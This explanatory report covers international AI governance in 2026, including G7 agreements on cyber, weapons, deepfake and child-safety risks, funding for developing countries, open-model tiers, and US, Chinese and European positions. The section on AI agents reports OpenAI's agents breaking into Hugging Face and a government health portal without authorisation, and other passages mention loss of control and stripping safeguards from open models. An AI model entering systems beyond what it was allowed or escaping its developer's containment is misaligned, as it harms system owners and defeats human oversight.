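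An agreed text can express concern about a risk or ask someone to act on it. In November 2026, G7 foreign ministers expressed concern that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). A month earlier, G7 finance ministers had agreed to hold exercises on such attacks, which counts as an action because anyone can later check whether the exercises took place. The actions in this table are voluntary, though companies can use the EU's code of practice to meet legal duties.

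| Risk | Texts that ask for an action | Texts that express only concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | G7 code of conduct, 2023 (test models); cyber agencies' joint guidelines, 2023 (secure AI systems); EU code of practice, 2025 (test models, report incidents); G7 finance ministers, October 2026 (hold exercises) | Bletchley Declaration, 2023; G7 digital ministers, May 2026; G7 chair's statement, October 2026; G7 foreign ministers, November 2026 |
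| Chemical and biological weapons | G7 code of conduct, 2023 (test models); Seoul ministers, 2024 (identify thresholds); EU code of practice, 2025 (test models) | Bletchley Declaration, 2023; G7 digital ministers, May 2026; G7 chair's statement, October 2026 |
| Deception and sexual abuse with synthetic media | G7 code of conduct, 2023 (label content); UN General Assembly, 2024 (encourage labels); G7 digital ministers, May 2026 (discuss detection, protect minors) | Bletchley Declaration, 2023; Paris summit statement, 2025 |
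| Loss of control | G7 code of conduct, 2023 (test for self-copying); Seoul ministers, 2024 (identify thresholds); EU code of practice, 2025 (test models) | Bletchley Declaration, 2023; G7 chair's statement, October 2026 |

### Cyberattacks

Criminals can use an AI model to attack a bank, or they can attack the AI system that the bank uses, for instance by feeding it false data. Most of the detailed advice from governments is about protecting AI systems.

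In November 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies led joint guidelines on secure AI development. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, including the whole G7, Australia, Nigeria and Singapore, but not China. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, release and daily operation. Under them, a company building an AI assistant for a hospital, for example, should consider likely attacks before it chooses a model, keep track of where its software and data come from, protect the model from theft, and watch for problems once staff are using it. The agencies also advised developers to restrict the actions of AI components that can change files or send output to other systems. These restrictions were meant mainly to guard against attackers, but they would also help contain an agent that misbehaves by itself.

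In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published advice on tracing weak components. It set out what a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program, should contain for an AI system. The seven headings cover the list itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, data, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for each model should name the producer and version, describe known weaknesses, and identify any earlier model that the producer adapted. It should also include a hash, a code calculated from the model's file that lets a buyer check that nobody has altered the file.

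Suppose researchers discover a hidden fault in one version of a popular open-weight model. A clinic with an ingredient list for its appointment software could quickly check whether the software contains that version. Without the list, the clinic would have to ask its supplier, which might have to ask its own supplier. But the clinic could not learn from the list whether the model could help a criminal.

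The agencies stated that these elements are not mandatory and create no requirements, but the announcement by the French agency ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), calls them "minimum requirements". A buyer who wants the list will have to ask for it in the contract.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central banks, considered how AI can help defenders, help attackers and be attacked itself. AI can spot unusual activity on a bank's network, but it can also write convincing fake messages to the bank's staff. The group also warned that if many banks rely on one AI provider, an incident there could affect them all. It suggested seven questions for financial institutions, including whether their emergency plans cover incidents specific to AI. The statement sets no "guidance or regulatory expectations", so it doesn't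 require institutions to act on these questions.

A year later, at a meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, the finance ministers approved tabletop exercises to test governments' own plans, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. Officials will talk through an invented crisis and use the results to revise their emergency manuals. Private banks may take part. One possible scenario is an attack on the infrastructure behind AI, according to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

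Governments had recent reasons to worry. LB.ua reports that South Korea's president had said there were signs that attackers were using AI models against banks. Jiji Press mentions AI misuse as one suspected cause of a sharp rise in unauthorised access to Japanese companies' computers. An exercise could expose practical gaps that a declaration would not, such as two central banks each expecting the other to call the AI developer.

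### Chemical and biological weapons

Two treaties already forbid their members to make these weapons, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to make it illegal for terrorists and other non-state groups to produce or acquire them. The talks on AI deal with the narrower problem of how to stop a model from supplying expertise that a would-be attacker lacks.

Governments have so far left most of the work on misuse and loss of control to developers, and only the EU can compel a company to reduce the risk. In its 2023 code, the G7 asks developers to test for dangerous abilities. The ministers in Seoul planned to set common thresholds but did not do so. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers acknowledged the danger but did not ask developers for any particular test or safeguard.

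The need for secrecy makes it harder for governments to agree on common tests for AI misuse than for cybersecurity. An agency can tell every hospital to update its software without teaching anyone how to attack a hospital. But a good test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon would include questions and correct answers that an attacker could use. A few institutes would probably have to keep the test to themselves, and other governments would have to trust their results.

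Governments can also make the materials for a biological attack harder to get, since an attacker needs them even with a model's advice. They can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Such checks would help even against an attacker using an open-weight model, which no one can withdraw once it is released. The G7 ministers' declaration does not mention these checks.

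### Deception and sexual abuse

The G7 code recommends that developers mark content as AI-generated when their systems produce it. But a fraudster can use a system that adds no marks, so governments are also interested in tools that examine an image or recording for signs that AI generated it. The G7 digital ministers planned more talks between national experts on these tools in 2026. The talks may contribute to France's Meta-detector, an open-source program that combines the results of several detectors.

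Combining detectors can greatly reduce false alarms. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine photographs, and their mistakes are independent, three or more will flag the same genuine photograph about 0.1 per cent of the time. In practice, detectors that learned from similar examples will often make the same mistakes, so the reduction would be smaller. Requiring three detectors to agree would also miss any fake that only one or two detect.

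Detection does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because proving that the image is false does not undo the humiliation. The G7 (2026) principles on protecting minors, which the ministers supported at the same Paris meeting, put more weight on prevention:

1. Services should check users' ages by reliable methods that protect privacy.
2. They should be safe by default, and their recommendation systems should not try to maximise minors' attention.
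3. Child sexual abuse material and crimes involving intimate images shared without consent must be prevented, including when the images are AI-generated.
4. Parents should have effective controls that respect privacy.
5. Minors should learn to use technology critically and be able to recognise synthetic content.
6. Services should assess and reduce risks, and offer ways to report harm that children can use.
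7. Services should work with researchers, parents and others, and share data with them.

The ministers also expressed particular concern about chatbots that draw children into deceptive, violent or manipulative exchanges.

In the declaration, the ministers "call on" companies to put the principles into practice, and accept that each jurisdiction may do so in its own way. This is weaker than the description given by Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister, who said the declaration would let governments be "far more demanding" of platforms and leave platforms no choice but to change, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Platforms will have to change only where national law requires it. Britain, for instance, had just finished consulting on possible bans or curfews for under-16s, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever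 joint approach to protecting children online*.

The third principle has the firmest legal basis, because child sexual abuse material is already illegal in every G7 country. The G7 ministers were more cautious about other intimate images, referring only to "criminal activity" and existing legal obligations, so the principle adds nothing where a country's law does not already cover intimate deepfakes of adults.

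In October 2026 France proposed an international platform for research on online risks to young people. 春夏冬 reports that Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the G7 ministers' discussion of this subject but not their discussion of frontier models. Protecting children is easier to discuss in a wider group because it does not require governments to reveal what the most powerful models can do.

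### How AI agents changed the agenda

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and, according to Australia, also breached a government health data portal. To the victim, such an incident looks much like any other cyberattack. But OpenAI had not authorised its agents to enter those systems, so the danger came from its failure to contain them.

Many of the same defences work against both misuse and loss of control. A hospital that keeps its software up to date is harder for criminals and stray AI agents to break into. But the threat of prison, which may deter a criminal, won't deter an AI agent, so the developer has to limit what its agents can reach, notice when one gets out, and warn the owners of any computers it has entered.

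Before the summer of 2026, few governments were discussing how to ensure this. Afterwards several of them responded:

- **Australia** publicly identified the company whose model was behind the breach of its portal.
- **Canada** called for an international body that would evaluate models before release.
- **France** sought a G7 group to share warnings. It obtained a chair's statement in October that named loss of control, and in November it launched the Paris Call with five other governments.
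- **The United States and China** agreed to set up their incident channel.
- **The United States** also declined to join France's proposed group, preferring its own assessment.

The break-in was only one cause of these developments. Washington and Beijing had agreed to restart their talks in May, and France had put secure AI on the G7's agenda before the summer. But the G7 digital ministers did not mention loss of control in May, and the incidents probably explain much of why their chair did in October.

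None of these responses requires a developer whose agent has entered someone's system to warn the owner. They would also have given limited help to Australia, which is in neither the G7 nor the US-China dialogue. Australia does belong to the international testing network, but that network compares test methods and does not pass on urgent warnings. An agent can enter a computer in any country, so a warning system for a few governments will leave out many likely victims.

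### A model that finds software flaws

A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank fix them or a criminal exploit them. The G7 governments' 2023 code of conduct tells developers to test for offensive cyber abilities, but adds that the same abilities can have defensive uses and may be worth keeping in a system.

In 2026, attackers exploited flaws on or before the day of their public disclosure in more than 70 per cent of cases, up from about 20 per cent in 2018, according to figures in LB.ua. The share rose by 20 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, but more than half of the increase since 2018 came before 2026, so the newest models cannot account for all of it. Still, the figures suggest that defenders who wait for a public warning are often too late, which is a good reason to let them search for flaws early.

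Britain's financial regulator has warned, however, that frontier models already find software flaws faster than financial firms can fix them. If a model found 400 flaws in a bank's software and the bank could fix 20 a week, the work would take 20 weeks. An attacker with the same model might need only one flaw that the bank had not yet fixed. In a declaration of 27 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) therefore advised organisations to fix the most critical flaws first. The Bank of England is working with banks on how to recover from a serious attack, because they can no longer assume that their defences will hold.

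If anyone may use the model, a small clinic can check its own systems for flaws, but criminals can start looking for them on the same day. If only selected defenders may use it, they get a head start on criminals, but the clinic has to rely on others to find and fix the flaws in its software.

The best organisations to choose would be those that maintain widely used software. A supplier that fixes a common operating system protects every clinic that installs the update, whereas a large bank that fixes its own program protects only itself and its customers. The working group similarly wanted the parties best able to deal with a risk to be responsible for it, and in particular wanted technology vendors to secure the products that small businesses use.

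Withholding the model from everyone denies attackers one tool, but it also stops defenders from using it to find flaws. The protection lasts only until someone else releases an equally capable model. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of the American order, defenders who had begun checking their software with it had to stop, while attackers using other models could continue. The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed days later would have restored access for some defenders. Each new partner could repair more software, but would also add to the risk that an insider or a thief would use the model for attacks.

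Governments have mixed motives about fixing software flaws, because their intelligence agencies use unrepaired ones to spy on other countries. The United States and Britain have procedures for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. A government that controls access to a powerful flaw-finding model could use it to protect its allies' hospitals and banks, or could keep some of the flaws it finds secret. The G7's digital ministers and cybersecurity agencies did not address this conflict in their May 2026 declarations.

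## How do the talks try to spread the benefits?

Governments have set up many schemes to share AI with countries that have no leading developers, but most offer advice, training or shared tools rather than money. The largest known pledge is about $400 million for Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit. The foundation had only just started spending by July 2026. The UN has proposed a $3 billion fund, but in February 2026 that amount was still a target.

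### What countries ask for

Suppose Malawi's agriculture ministry wants an app that tells farmers, in Chichewa, what is wrong with a crop. The ministry needs computing power to run the app and a model it is allowed to adapt. It also needs text and recordings in Chichewa, which are scarce online, and staff who can tell good advice from bad. If other countries later write the tests such apps must pass, Malawi will want a say in what those tests require.

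Some governments also want developing countries to build AI themselves. Two Indian officials, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, wrote that access to computing power, data and ways of putting AI to use would turn these countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, which is far more computing power than a ministry needs to run one app.

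Few countries have that much computing power. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Per person, the United States has roughly 140 times as much as the countries outside the top two, which include rich ones such as Japan and Germany. A Malawian developer can rent American chips over the internet, so access is less unequal than ownership, but the developer then depends on foreign prices and permission.

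India has tried to close the gap by subsidising access to computing power. The country's Press Information Bureau says its national pool has more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that most AI models run on. If they all trained one model at 400 trillion operations a second each, the model would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about eight days. But many users share the pool, so no single developer gets close to that much computing power.

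The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposes that India share its public supercomputers with other countries. A first hub would give developers credits for computing time, host models in many languages and train government staff. The paper cites N-ATLAS, an open multilingual model from Nigeria, as an example of what countries could build and share.

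### Pledges, spending and results

| Scheme | Money | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, Paris, February 2025 | Over $400 million committed; goal of $2.5 billion over five years | Had just started spending in July 2026; has published a map of open-source AI |
| Charter and platforms, New Delhi, February 2026 | None in the declaration | 22 countries signed the charter |
| G7 tools for small firms, 2025–2026 | None in the ministers' texts | Blueprint in December 2025; readiness tool announced in May 2026 |
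| AI Hub for Sustainable Development, Italy | No figure in the G7's 2026 declaration | Ministers report deeper partnerships in Africa, without totals |
| Global Fund on AI, UN | Target of $3 billion | Proposed |
| China's capacity-building plan, September 2024 | No overall budget in the plan | Workshops and a group of supporting countries at the UN |

Current AI's first funders included the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation, according to its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation puts the initial investment at $400 million. Seventeen months later, total commitments were only slightly higher, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*. To be on an even pace towards its funding goal, Current AI would have needed about $700 million by then. France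 put in €100 million, less than a thousandth of the €109 billion in AI investment it announced at the same summit.

The foundation wants to build a "public option", AI that anyone can use for free. One early result is a map of existing open-source AI, which should help funders see what is missing. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that the first version describes 421 products in detail, including 85 models and 50 datasets. Another 24,400 items had not yet been sorted.

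The New Delhi summit produced more schemes but no money for them. In the declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments "take note of" a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) reports that 22 countries signed the charter. The ministry's list of countries endorsing the declaration has grown to 90, so most of them probably did not sign the charter.

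The declaration also mentions a Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another. Ethiopia might use it to find an Indian AI tool that advises farmers on crops and adapt it, which would be cheaper than building one from scratch. But a use that a government considers successful can still hurt people. Amnesty International criticised the summit for failing to secure concrete commitments on harmful uses such as predictive policing and automated welfare decisions, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). If a welfare system saved money by wrongly cutting off claimants, other countries could copy the error along with the software. The summit's Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and technical tools, could help them catch the error, but using it is voluntary.

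The G7 has mainly tried to help small firms in its own economies, which adopt AI more slowly than large ones. At their 2025 summit, the leaders introduced an adoption roadmap for these firms and promised developing countries investment and shared knowledge, according to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* (2025). That December, ministers welcomed a Canadian blueprint of policies and examples. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) recommends shared computing infrastructure, better datasets, staff training and open models. It also suggests that firms join together to buy licences or hire a specialist.

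In May 2026 the ministers added a readiness tool, developed with the OECD, to help a firm judge its own skills and digital systems before it buys anything. They planned to offer it to all companies on an online G7 training hub. None of this commits a government to spend money, and the ministers set no target for how many small firms should be using AI by a given date.

Italy's AI Hub for Sustainable Development is the G7 scheme aimed most directly at poorer countries. Italy launched it with the UN Development Programme to work with African governments and companies. The G7 ministers said in May that the hub was helping to speed up the use of AI, expand computing infrastructure and support start-ups. To show whether it works, they would need to report how many chips African developers had received and how many start-ups had survived, but they gave neither figure.

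### A fund without a compulsory payer

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in February 2026 for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. According to the UN transcript of his speech, the target is $3 billion, which he described as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Split evenly among 130 developing countries, that would be about $23 million each, enough to train many people but not to build a frontier model.

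Governments had asked only for voluntary ways of paying, and had stressed private investors and philanthropy, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes several:

- **Bonds:** The fund would borrow against donors' future pledges and spend the money at once. Donors have financed vaccines this way since 2006.
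- **Debt forgiveness:** A creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent the money on AI skills and equipment instead. This frees real money only if the country would otherwise have repaid.
- **Payment by results:** The fund would release grants as a country met agreed goals. Donors could see what they were getting, but the poorest governments might be unable to pay the early costs.
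- **Joint financing:** Development banks would pay for projects alongside the fund, or public and private investors would together back local companies.

All of these depend on someone choosing to contribute. Bonds would bring the money forward, but donors would still have to pay it.

In September 2024, China published an action plan on AI capacity-building that offered developing countries training, research cooperation and help with infrastructure, and promised ten workshops by the end of 2025. China and Zambia then set up a group of supporting countries at the UN. Workshops can teach officials to choose a system, but they still need hardware to run it. China's larger contribution may be the open-weight models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which a developer in Zambia can download without joining any programme.

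### What "open" means

Developers use "open" to describe very different things, from models whose components are all public to models that users may download but not sell. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers tried to clarify the terms. Their non-binding text, G7 (2026) *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, sets out four tiers of openness, all of which require the developer to release the model's weights and the code for running it free of charge.

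| Tier | Training code | Training data | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Released | Released in full | None |
| Open Source AI | Released | Released, or described in detail where sharing is impossible | None |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | None |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Allowed, for example on commercial use or by country |

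Staff of the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, helped draft the text over three months. Critics had objected that the organisation's own definition of open-source AI let developers withhold some training data. The G7 text has a separate tier for each side's position.

If the model behind Malawi's crop app were in any of the first three tiers, the ministry could adapt it and let a local company sell the result. For a fourth-tier model, it would have to read the licence first. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, did not grant the usual rights to companies based in the EU.

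But the tiers do not measure danger. A model whose licence bans work on weapons would fall into the lowest tier, because the ban counts as a restriction on use, while a powerful model with no such ban could reach a higher one. A terrorist would ignore the ban, so a government worried about misuse would need to know what the model can do, which the tier does not show.

### Should the most capable models be open?

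Supporters of open models say these models spread benefits furthest because users do not need the developer's continued permission. When Anthropic suspended its two best models in June 2026, customers everywhere lost access at once, but a clinic with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. The clinic could also keep patients' records on its own computers and adapt the model to a local language. Martin Tisné, who helped found Current AI, told Fortune (2025) that AI could either concentrate power in a few firms or spread it through open models.

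A free model can still be expensive to run. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 400 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least five 80-gigabyte chips. One with 7 billion weights fits on a good laptop. Tisné also favoured smaller models because they use less energy and are easier to deploy safely.

Opponents of openly releasing the most capable models point out that a developer cannot recall a released model, or block the accounts of criminals who use it to break into hospital computer systems. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, with much the same methods they would use to teach it a language such as Chichewa. In its text, the G7 praises openness at length but leaves malicious use and accountability largely to "future work".

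Supporters of open models reply that criminals can often get the same help elsewhere. This is a good argument when a model adds little to what is already available, but it is weak for the first model that can guide an amateur through making a virus. Most of what poorer countries ask for, such as translation or crop advice, does not need a model that dangerous. Governments could therefore support open models for these uses and ask developers to withhold the weights of any model that passes a danger threshold. However, governments have not agreed on a threshold, and a model's small size will not remain a reliable sign that it is harmless, because small models keep improving.

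### When the same money buys benefits and safety

The two agendas compete for attention at summits. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) describes how the summits' focus moved from one to the other. Ministers have limited time at a summit, and a host can fill all of it with discussions of investment. Whether the agendas also compete for money depends on how it is spent.

The foundation Current AI plans to pay for datasets that suit local needs. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants to look it up, but speaks no English. Suppose the foundation paid for 10,000 such photographs, with farmers' questions in their own language and answers from crop scientists. Developers could train a model on 9,000 of them, and testers could keep the other 1,000 secret to check the model's advice before release. If 30 of its answers recommended a dangerous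 dose of pesticide, the developer would know to fix it. The dataset would then have made the model both more useful and safer.

The foundation would have to fund that second use deliberately. If it published all 10,000 examples, more developers could learn from them, but a model might then score well on the test because it had already seen the answers. Setting 1,000 aside makes the training set slightly smaller but gives people a test they can trust.

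The dataset would not help show whether the underlying model could escape from its developer's computers or help someone build a biological weapon. Testing for those dangers takes secure facilities, specialists in weapons and cyberattacks, and access to the model before release. In this case, money spent on crop photographs leaves less for safety. Few developing countries could pay for such tests alone, so they would need results from an institute abroad. A capacity-building fund could pay for staff who know how to interpret those results.

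Releasing the finished crop adviser as an open model would again put the two aims in conflict. Farmers could use it without a connection or a subscription, and other countries could adapt it. But if scientists found a wrong dose in its advice a year later, the developer could only publish a corrected version, and couldn't replace the copies already on farmers' phones.

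## What does each power want?

The United States wants other countries to build on American AI, and it rejects any international body with authority over the technology. China wants equal access to the technology, a bigger role for the UN and firm human control of AI. It is also racing to catch up with the United States. The EU wants common rules and less dependence on American companies. Britain wants to stay close to the United States and to have its own experts who understand the most capable models. The sharpest dispute is over advanced chips, because China sees American limits on selling them as an attempt to hold it back.

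### The United States

President Biden attached safety conditions to advanced AI. In October 2023 he ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In his last week in office, his Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to the best models and large clusters of chips. It also controlled exports of advanced models' weights, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

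Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, and his administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule. That July the White House published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its introduction, which the American think tank CNAS annotates in *Noteworthy* (2025), argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan therefore calls for the United States to sell allies everything from chips to applications, because otherwise they will buy from its rivals.

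The plan criticizes much of the diplomacy of the previous two years. It names the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, and says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition. It still calls for American diplomats to stay in these bodies and argue for innovation and American values.

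In New Delhi, Kratsios gave the fullest defence of this position. He said that rules based on speculative risks protect the biggest companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, and he thinks fearful governments did great harm by abandoning that technology for decades. He also argued that AI governance should be local because people in different countries need different things from AI, and that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely.

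The argument that regulation favours big companies is a good one against rules that apply to everyone, because a test that costs $2 million is a small expense for OpenAI but might bankrupt a start-up. The argument is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest models, such as the systemic-risk duties in the EU's AI Act, since few start-ups can afford to train such a model.

Kratsios offered other countries "real AI sovereignty", meaning American technology that they would own and run, with American loans to help pay for it and volunteers to help install it. Four months later the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two best models, so a ministry that owned its data centre might still lose the model its staff relied on. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* also criticises the action plan for treating partners mostly as customers or as obstacles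 to bring into compliance. The plan does propose tariffs on allies that sell China products that American companies are not allowed to sell there.

The administration gave mixed signals in 2026. It agreed to the incident channel with China and spoke of exchanging testing methods, but refused to join France's G7 group. In a speech at the APEC summit in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and said he would not allow anything that would "control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). These positions are easier to reconcile if Washington mainly objects to outsiders judging American models, since the channel with Beijing gives no one the power to test them and Washington can leave it at any time.

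### China

China's case starts from the idea that AI belongs to everyone. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". He called for helping developing countries build capacity, to narrow the AI divide and avoid a "new historical injustice". This argument is powerful for governments of countries that industrialised late or under colonial rule, and the American action plan contains no real answer to it.

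Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, or about eight a year for each country if split evenly among 130. He also promised AI centres run with six regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The Daily Jagran reports that he also proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies.

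The second part of China's case is sovereignty. Chinese officials want each government to choose its own rules for AI, including what a chatbot may say about politics. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, doubts that Beijing would apply this principle to everyone. Taiwan is building a language model with its own data to depend less on Chinese ones, and she finds it hard to imagine China supporting that.

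Xi also said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments should "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says this was his first known reference to loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged behind, and have given it more attention as those models have neared the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is sincere or tactical.

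In the same speech, Xi celebrated China's AI industries, which he valued at more than a trillion yuan. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains that these models appeal to governments worried about their sovereignty because an open model gives them more control than a contract with an American provider. Both powers therefore promise other countries independence while hoping those countries will build on their technology.

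### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU argues for common rules partly on commercial grounds. A company that wants to sell in all 27 member states can follow one AI Act instead of 27 national laws, and customers may trust a product more if a regulator can punish its maker. At the Evian summit, French President Emmanuel Macron called regulation "imperative" because AI now affects democracies and societies, Financial Express reports.

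European governments also want to depend less on the companies they regulate. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. But Europe still needs American models. According to The National, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said at Evian that Europe had to catch up, but that he also hoped for close coordination with Washington because the technology should be available to all countries. These aims conflict in the short term. If the Commission orders an American company to change a model, the company can withdraw it from Europe. Since June 2026 European officials have also had to consider that Washington might withdraw a model before the company does.

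Britain has no market of that size and has relied on expertise. Its institute employs specialists who test frontier models, usually under voluntary agreements with the developers. The case for this approach is that a minister who cannot check a company's claims has to trust them, whatever the law says. Most of the leading developers are American, so Britain needs good relations with Washington if its specialists are to have access to many of the leading models.

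In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. This focus left out people who might lose a job or a loan because of a biased system. Much of the old work continued, because weapons and cyberattacks had been central at Bletchley. The new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of "safety".

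Britain's closeness to the United States has brought it limited protection. The two countries signed a technology deal in September 2025 that included joint work by their testing institutes, but Washington paused it three months later in a trade dispute. The order on Anthropic's models treated British users like any other foreigners.

### Japan, Canada and India

Japan has mediated mainly between Europe and the United States, and its Hiroshima code suited both. Its 2025 AI law falls between their approaches, asking companies to cooperate with the government but setting no fines. Japan is less able to mediate with China because it joins the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment.

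Canada is close to the US government but increasingly worried by it. According to Financial Express, Prime Minister Mark Carney said at Evian that countries would be making a mistake if they learned nothing from losing access to advanced models. He has since tried to build support among governments for an international body that would evaluate models, and Canada signed France's Paris Call. Canada has neither Europe's market nor a developer as large as OpenAI, so its influence comes from its ideas and from talking to all sides.

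India can talk to both the United States and China. It belongs to BRICS, was a guest at the G7 in 2026, and persuaded both countries to endorse the New Delhi declaration. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that India rejects the idea of AI as a race between two powers more confidently than any other country. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes India's wish to be a counterweight to both, but quotes a participant who saw hardly any Chinese presence in New Delhi. India's difficult relations with China may make it hard for India to broker talks between the two countries.

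### Chips and export controls

Export controls are rules on what companies may sell abroad. The United States uses them to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. The policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | American step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the tools for making them |
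| November 2023 | Requires licences for sales to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends licensing to most of the world |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Reverses a ban and promises to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China |
| January 2026 | Sets conditions for licensed sales to China |
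| November 2026 | Restricts sales to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and formally cancels the Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 conditions in the Federal Register cap a chipmaker's total shipments of each type of chip to China at half of what it ships to users in the United States.

The November rule covers rented chips. A company in Shenzhen that cannot buy enough chips to train a model could rent 10,000 from a Malaysian company and use them over the internet, without the chips ever entering China. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published in May by BIS, the American export control agency, confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to receive such chips, but in this example the owner is Malaysian. Under the new rule, the American seller needs a licence if the data centre provides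 a lot of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of smuggling. The rule exempts systems that online shops and social media companies use.

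Supporters of controls argue that chips are the part of AI a government can withhold, because very few factories can make advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy a published model. The White House plan treats computing power as a source of economic strength and new military abilities. On that view, selling it to a rival makes little sense.

Xi responded in Shanghai that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above others'. The American export controls also affect countries that have no dispute with Washington. For example, a hospital group in Brazil may now have to wait for an American licence. The controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips.

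The damage to trust comes partly from American inconsistency. A Reuters report in the Korea Times notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before he meets Chinese leaders, as happened with the November rule. Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026) reports that Trump denied any serious rift between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but said that one wanted friendly relations with Beijing and the other a "blow-up". Chinese officials can reasonably doubt that the controls are about security if Washington will trade chips for soybean purchases, but they may also wonder what they would gain by cooperating on safety if chips are never up for negotiation.

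The same people also handle both subjects. Bessent leads the American side in the AI dialogue, and the Commerce Department said his Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. In the interview where he described the understanding on military AI, he also said the United States would restrict chip sales to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If he proposes an exchange of testing methods, a Chinese negotiator will naturally ask whether China's answers could help him write the next rule.

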